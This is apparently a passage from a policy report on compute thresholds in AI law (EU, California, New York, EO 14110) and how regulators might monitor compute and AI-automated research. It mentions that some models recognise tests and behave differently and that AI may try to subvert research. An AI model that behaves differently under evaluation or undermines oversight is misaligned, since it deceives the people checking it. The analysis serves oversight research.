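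New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law from January 1, 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same limits of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million.

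The closest thing to compute monitoring in American law was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to notify the government before a training run above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about what 100,000 H100s can perform in 16-bit calculations.

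| Rule | Compute trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations for a run, 10²⁰ per second for a cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |

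None of the state duties would produce a series of compute figures. Under New York State Senate bill S. 8828, the report required with each new model must include details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but need not include its training compute. Large developers must also file a statement every two years with their addresses, owners and contacts. The office in charge may ask for more in that statement, so it could add compute without a new law. As the text stands, officials would learn that a developer had passed 10²⁶ operations, but not whether it had used twice or fifty times that much.

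### How many models will cross the lines

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will grow quickly if training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), up from about 30 publicly available models in April 2025. It forecasts 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148), up from two. The number of models crossing each threshold would also rise every year, so an agency that hired staff for the first 30 would have far too few.

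The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, which Kumar and Manning assume will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide the training compute among models of different sizes as developers did between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, training released models took about 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which left about 7 × 10²⁵ for the rest of this group, enough for seven models of 10²⁵ each.

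A count based on released models can understate or overstate the law's reach. The database behind it omits many less notable models, and companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties. But the count also includes some models above the compute threshold that are never offered in Europe. The distribution across model sizes may also have changed since 2023, when there were no reasoning models and companies disclosed more. Because companies now disclose less, the forecast will be hard to check in 2028.

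Kumar and Manning forecast a much steadier count if the threshold moves with the largest training run. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 (90% interval 6 to 35). The regulator's workload would stay about the same, and developers of models far behind the frontier would no longer be covered.

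A developer would struggle to apply this threshold because it would need to know the size of its rivals' runs. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold today would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If someone has secretly trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it should be 5 × 10²⁶. When the California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold tied directly to the latest run does badly on both criteria. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by collecting compute figures in confidence and announcing a fixed threshold for each coming year.

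### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

The same amount of training compute produces more capable models every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, what took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later (10²⁶/3³). An equally capable successor to a model well above California's threshold would then fall below even the EU's. The successor might need somewhat more compute, because some of the best methods help small models less than large ones.

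Meanwhile, the compute used in frontier training runs is rising. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it will be 125 times larger in three years. A threshold set at the size of today's largest run would by then cover many models trained with less than a hundredth of the frontier's compute.

Whether a government should raise or lower its threshold therefore depends on what it is worried about. Suppose it chose 10²⁶ FLOP because models of that size could help an amateur make a biological weapon. After three years, it would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10²⁴ to keep catching models with that ability, or raise it to 1.25 × 10²⁸ if it mainly wanted to watch whoever was furthest ahead. These figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that compute will remain a good way to find the most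 capable models as long as larger runs keep producing more capable models, even while it gets worse at finding every model above a given level of ability.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the EU's threshold and that tens of models were likely to cross it within months, but the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission later described the threshold as "currently under review", and the Act as amended in July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵. The Act requires the Commission to change the number when necessary but sets no deadline. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the state's definitions.

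### What a FLOP count leaves out

Training thresholds don't count inference compute, so two companies with identical training runs may get very different amounts of work from their AI. Chip totals partly make up for this by showing who could run the most copies of a model. They reveal little about small-scale misuse, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, and engineers can often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware.

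Some dangerous abilities may not need much training compute either. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. Executive Order 14110 allowed for such cases by setting a limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general limit. Changes made after training can take even less compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, work that a register of large data centres would not have recorded.

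Unreleased models are another gap. New York State Senate bill S. 8828 requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party for use. Anthropic would therefore not have to publish a report on the three unreleased models it finished between July and October. For internal use, a large developer must instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. This gives officials useful information, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary. The requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors and little revenue would be exempt.

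For anyone watching for early transformative AI, the most serious gap in compute monitoring is progress from AI doing research, which METR thinks has sped up progress at Anthropic without faster growth in training compute. Faster research also makes compute thresholds outdated sooner. If methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take only 1.4 × 10²³ three years later, barely enough for the Commission to count it as a general-purpose model.

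### Capability tests and measures of automated research

Testing what a model can do doesn't require knowing how much compute it took. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can already act on benchmarks or an alert from its scientific panel when a model falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. But test answers often leak, and scores often approach the maximum. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of every test Anthropic used for hacking ability. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

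Tests of one model also don't show how much of a company's research AI is doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track this and whether people can still oversee the work. Some come from experiments, such as comparing AI alone with people and with mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others come from surveys, logs of daily work or company accounts. For instance, a company would record how researchers spend their time, how often AI-written code turns out to have faults, and what AI agents may do without a person's approval.

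The metric closest to compute monitoring splits a company's total FLOP among training, experiments, internal use of AI and service to customers. Suppose a company uses 5 units of compute for its own AI agents and 50 for customers, then 60 and 160 a year later. The ratio of internal to customer use has risen from 0.1 to nearly 0.4, whereas company growth alone would have left it unchanged. This suggests that AI is doing much more of the company's own work, though falling customer demand could also raise the ratio.

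A companion metric is the share of research spending that goes on compute:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending

If a company spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else, its capital share is 75%. If those amounts grow to $10 billion and $1.5 billion, its capital share rises to 87%. The increase might mean that AI is replacing researchers or only that the company is training larger models. Data on how the company divides its compute would help to show which, so the metrics are much more informative together.

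Chan and colleagues consider both metrics fairly easy to collect, because companies have to track their spending anyway. Publishing them is harder, because a breakdown of compute would show rivals a company's resources and priorities. Chan and colleagues rate this breakdown as highly sensitive. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for both metrics, for the use of AI in major decisions and for incidents in which AI tries to subvert research, and perhaps publish only industry totals.

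Even good figures could arrive late, because most of the 14 metrics record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues also warn that the link between automation and the speed of research may be very uneven. AI could take over nearly every step of research while people remained the bottleneck in one step, such as choosing what to work on. The metrics would then show a great deal of automation but little acceleration. If AI later took over that last step, progress might speed up sharply while the metrics hardly moved. Companies may also define the categories differently from one another, or play down automation because they fear government intervention.

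Infrequent reporting can also miss brief changes. A yearly figure would not show a change like OpenAI's week-long reassignment of chips in August 2026, and a quarterly figure might not either.

### Evaluators inside companies and limits on research compute

Outside evaluators can check figures that a company has reason to distort. METR's work at Anthropic shows what evaluators can learn with access to internal data, and what they may be unable to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organizations to collect some of the data using a standard procedure, which would also make the results easier to compare.

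In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this became law in Europe in August 2025. New York's law is weaker on third-party evaluation. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far those parties were involved with each new model, but it doesn't give evaluators a right to enter a company or see its data. Evaluators therefore have to be invited, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite them.

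If research compute drives much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, a government might want to track it separately or even limit it. Tracking would require a breakdown like the one Chan and colleagues propose, and an independent check of it. A limit would be much harder to enforce. Sastry and colleagues discuss capping the compute a customer can rent from a cloud company, and building chips that can't exchange data quickly with more than a set number of others, which would prevent very large training runs. They call the ideas that rely on modified chips highly speculative.

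Neither method works well for research compute. A developer with its own data centre doesn't need a cloud company, and many small experiments would run on chips that couldn't join a large cluster. A company could also describe internal work as service to customers, especially if the same model does both. Inspectors would have to examine what individual jobs were for, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Under a limit on research compute, developers could still look for better methods that need fewer experiments, and those who found them would gain an advantage.

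### Privacy, secrecy and power

A government that monitored computing in general could learn a great deal about people's private, political and working lives. The first safeguard Sastry and colleagues recommend is to exclude consumer hardware and small-scale use. They also discuss a "know your customer" rule, which would require cloud companies to find out who is renting large amounts of compute. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the rule would affect few individuals. On their assumptions of 30% utilisation and $5.60 an hour for an H100, renting the chips for such a run would have cost about $520 million in early 2024. But this cost falls as chips improve. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, it falls by about 70% in three years, and a rule with a fixed threshold starts to cover much smaller firms.

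The greater danger for companies is a leak. An agency that knew how much compute every leading developer had, and how they used it, would be an obvious target for spies. Staff who left the agency for one of the companies would take some of that knowledge with them. Leaked figures could show a rival how much it would have to spend to match a given model, and so help spread the abilities the agency was watching for.

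Not knowing rivals' capabilities can also be dangerous. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure for a larger American arsenal. Reliable figures on rivals' compute might prevent a similar mistake, although Sastry and colleagues accept that more openness could intensify a race in some cases.

They also look to nuclear arms control for ways to check a claim without learning much else. Inspectors have used "information barriers", devices that confirm that a warhead matches its description without revealing its design. A chip might prove that a training run had stayed below a limit while revealing only a yes or no. That would be enough to enforce the limit, but measuring whether compute is doubling every five months or every ten requires quantities. Getting them will mean accepting either some loss of secrecy or totals that combine several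 companies.

The risk of concentrated power depends heavily on whether the government only measures compute or also controls it. A remote switch that could turn off chips would give enormous power to whoever held it, including a hacker or an authoritarian government. A registry of chips carries less risk, but officials could use it to find chips to seize. Sastry and colleagues would impose controls in advance only for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They also want the limits on a regulator's powers written into law where possible, with court review, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors and public reports.

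New York State Senate bill S. 8828 protects companies' confidential information in several ways. The summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, and only authorised staff may see them. A company may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the removal as far as it can without revealing them, and keep the full version for five years. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information on incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover compute. These protections also make it harder for the public to judge whether the office is doing its job.
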